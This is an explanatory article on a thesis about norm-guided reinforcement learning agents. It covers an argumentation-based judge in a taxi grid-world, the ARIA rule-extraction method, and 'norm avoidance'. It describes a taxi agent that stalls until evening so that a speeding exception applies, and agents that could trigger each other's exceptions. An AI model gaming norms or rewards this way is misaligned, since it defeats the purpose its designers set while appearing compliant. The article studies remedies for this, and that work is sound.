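Alcaraz tested both selection rules on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to a building, which earns 100 points. At each step, it chooses a direction and whether to drive slowly or fast. It loses 1 point for a slow step and 0.5 for a fast one.

Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that speeding is allowed if the taxi has a passenger and is running late in the evening, and that stopping on the road is allowed while the taxi is in service. The police argue that the first exception does not apply in cities and the second does not apply where there is parking nearby. One passenger is waiting on the road, and another can be picked up at a parking space with a penalty of 5 points.

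Each agent trained for two million steps in the first two versions of the game, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. Alcaraz then observed a separate run of the learned policy.

| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic game | 77 points, out of a possible 79 without violations |
| B | Steps without a passenger are free, and picking one up earns extra points | 140.5 points, the maximum without violations |
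| C | A simulated human operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite the exceptions | The taxi obeyed the operator |
| D | There is a short cut across one pavement cell | The strict agent avoided it, while the agent with δ = 1 took it |

In version A, the taxi lost two points because it couldn't tell exactly when morning would end, and moved back one step instead of picking up its passenger. In version B, its rewards fell at first as it learned to avoid the passenger on the road, then rose again when it found the passenger at the parking space.

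The results show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but they come from one small map and single runs of the final policies. They also provide little evidence about near-ties, because the tolerant agent in version D earned more by committing a real violation rather than by correcting a small estimation error.

Working out which arguments to accept should not be a bottleneck, since it took an average of 6 milliseconds for a framework with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. But the system has not yet been combined with deep Q-learning, which Alcaraz lists as future work.

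### Extracting the arguments from data

Most users can't be expected to write out their own arguments. *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) therefore presents a program, called ARIA in the thesis, that extracts these arguments from records of decisions. It starts with a single argument for the decision it is trying to predict and adds attacks one at a time. At each stage, it continues from whichever framework found so far makes the fewest wrong predictions, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attacks.

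ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy on six standard datasets, which cover congressional votes, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, while a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, averaged 89.5%. ARIA's lead comes entirely from one dataset on heart disease, where it scored 79.3% against 57.8%. On the other five, the support vector machine did slightly better, at 95.9% against 93.9%.

ARIA also reached 98.4% on data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save. In one scenario, the extracted arguments supported saving two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally. The reasons given were the legal crossing and the equal number of children on each side.

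These figures measure how well the arguments predict decisions, but the arguments may not match people's actual reasons. ARIA also finds only the exceptions, so another method has to identify the norm first. Alcaraz reviews 35 such methods. He tested ARIA separately from the taxi and did not train an agent on the arguments it extracted.

### When the agent creates its own exception

In version B of the taxi game, the taxi exploited a loophole by waiting until evening, when the exception for late taxis allowed it to drive fast, instead of going straight to its passenger. Waiting carried no penalty, and each fast step with a passenger carried half the penalty of a slow one. The judge found no violation because the speed limit was not in force.

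*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls it norm avoidance when an agent keeps to the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose. The thesis compares this to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, used the same exception legitimately.

Norm avoidance resembles other ways of gaming a reward, such as prolonging a run to collect more points for compliance. With norm avoidance, though, the agent may do its task well and every penalty may be correct. The flaw is that the agent can control whether the exception applies. Better-written norms can close some loopholes, but Alcaraz doubts that designers can foresee them all, and a stricter rule might also penalize the genuine dog lovers.

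To define the problem, he separates non-compliance from violation. An agent that does something forbidden is non-compliant even if an exception applies, but it commits a violation only if none does. A non-compliant action under an exception is norm avoidance if either of these conditions fails:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and no route to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
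- The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have avoided triggering it.

Read literally, this rule disallows nearly every use of an exception, since an agent would have to meet both conditions at once. Alcaraz's test cases fit a slightly different rule. In them, an agent may use an exception if it has no compliant way left to reach its goal and the exception either came from outside or was an unavoidable side effect of pursuing another goal.

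### Three remedies

An agent that only minimizes violations can't detect norm avoidance, so Alcaraz has it learn additional Q-functions. One estimates whether an exception will arise, and another estimates whether the agent will be non-compliant, with or without an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if it could have taken another action that would have made the exception less likely. The taxi is therefore responsible for its late-evening exception, because it could have delivered the passenger earlier.

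The estimate for exceptions records only whether an exception will arise, not how long it will last. If it included duration, a longer route would seem to involve "more" of an exception, and the agent would appear responsible for the exception just because it took that route.

Alcaraz proposes three ways of ranking the agent's objectives:

- **Lex** first minimizes violations, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and then maximizes the task reward.
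- **Lex-C** adds two objectives before the task reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to minimize all non-compliance, whoever caused the exception.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses the agent if it triggered the exception while pursuing another goal by legitimate means.

He compared them in six small cases. In the first two, a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. In the next two, an energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. In the last two, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late.

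| Case | Cause of the exception | Compliant route to the goal? | Second goal? | Desired behaviour | Which remedies succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The road is blocked | Outside | No | No | Drive on the pavement | All three |
| 2. The road is blocked, but there is a detour | Outside | Yes | No | Take the detour | Lex-C and Lex-O |
| 3. The system takes less energy so that it can buy more | Agent | No | No | Don't buy | All three |
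| 4. The system takes less energy in order to help its neighbours | Agent | No | Yes | Help them, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5. The tram waits for extra passengers, then speeds | Agent | Yes | No | Leave on time | All three |
| 6. The tram waits at an especially busy stop | Agent | Yes | Yes | Wait, then keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | All three |

Lex fails in case 2 because the agent didn't block the road, so driving on the pavement doesn't count against it. Lex-C fails in case 4 because it treats the agent as having caused the exception, even though the agent was helping its neighbours. Whether the agent should benefit from its generosity is a matter of opinion, and Alcaraz suggests that anyone who thinks it shouldn't could use Lex-C instead.

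An agent that just maximized reward behaved correctly only in case 1. But that agent ignores norms, so comparing the remedies with it doesn't show how much they improve on ordinary norm-guided training. The cases are also small and deterministic, with at most nine states each. Lex-C and Lex-O need a designer to label the agent's goals, while Lex does not.

The test for responsibility could be hard to apply in a less predictable world. Under the test, the agent is responsible if any other action has a better estimate, however small the difference. With learned values, another action would often have a better estimate by chance, so the test would probably need a margin like δ. The test also covers only one agent at a time. Alcaraz points out that two agents could each trigger the exception that the other one needs, and the remedies would not detect it.
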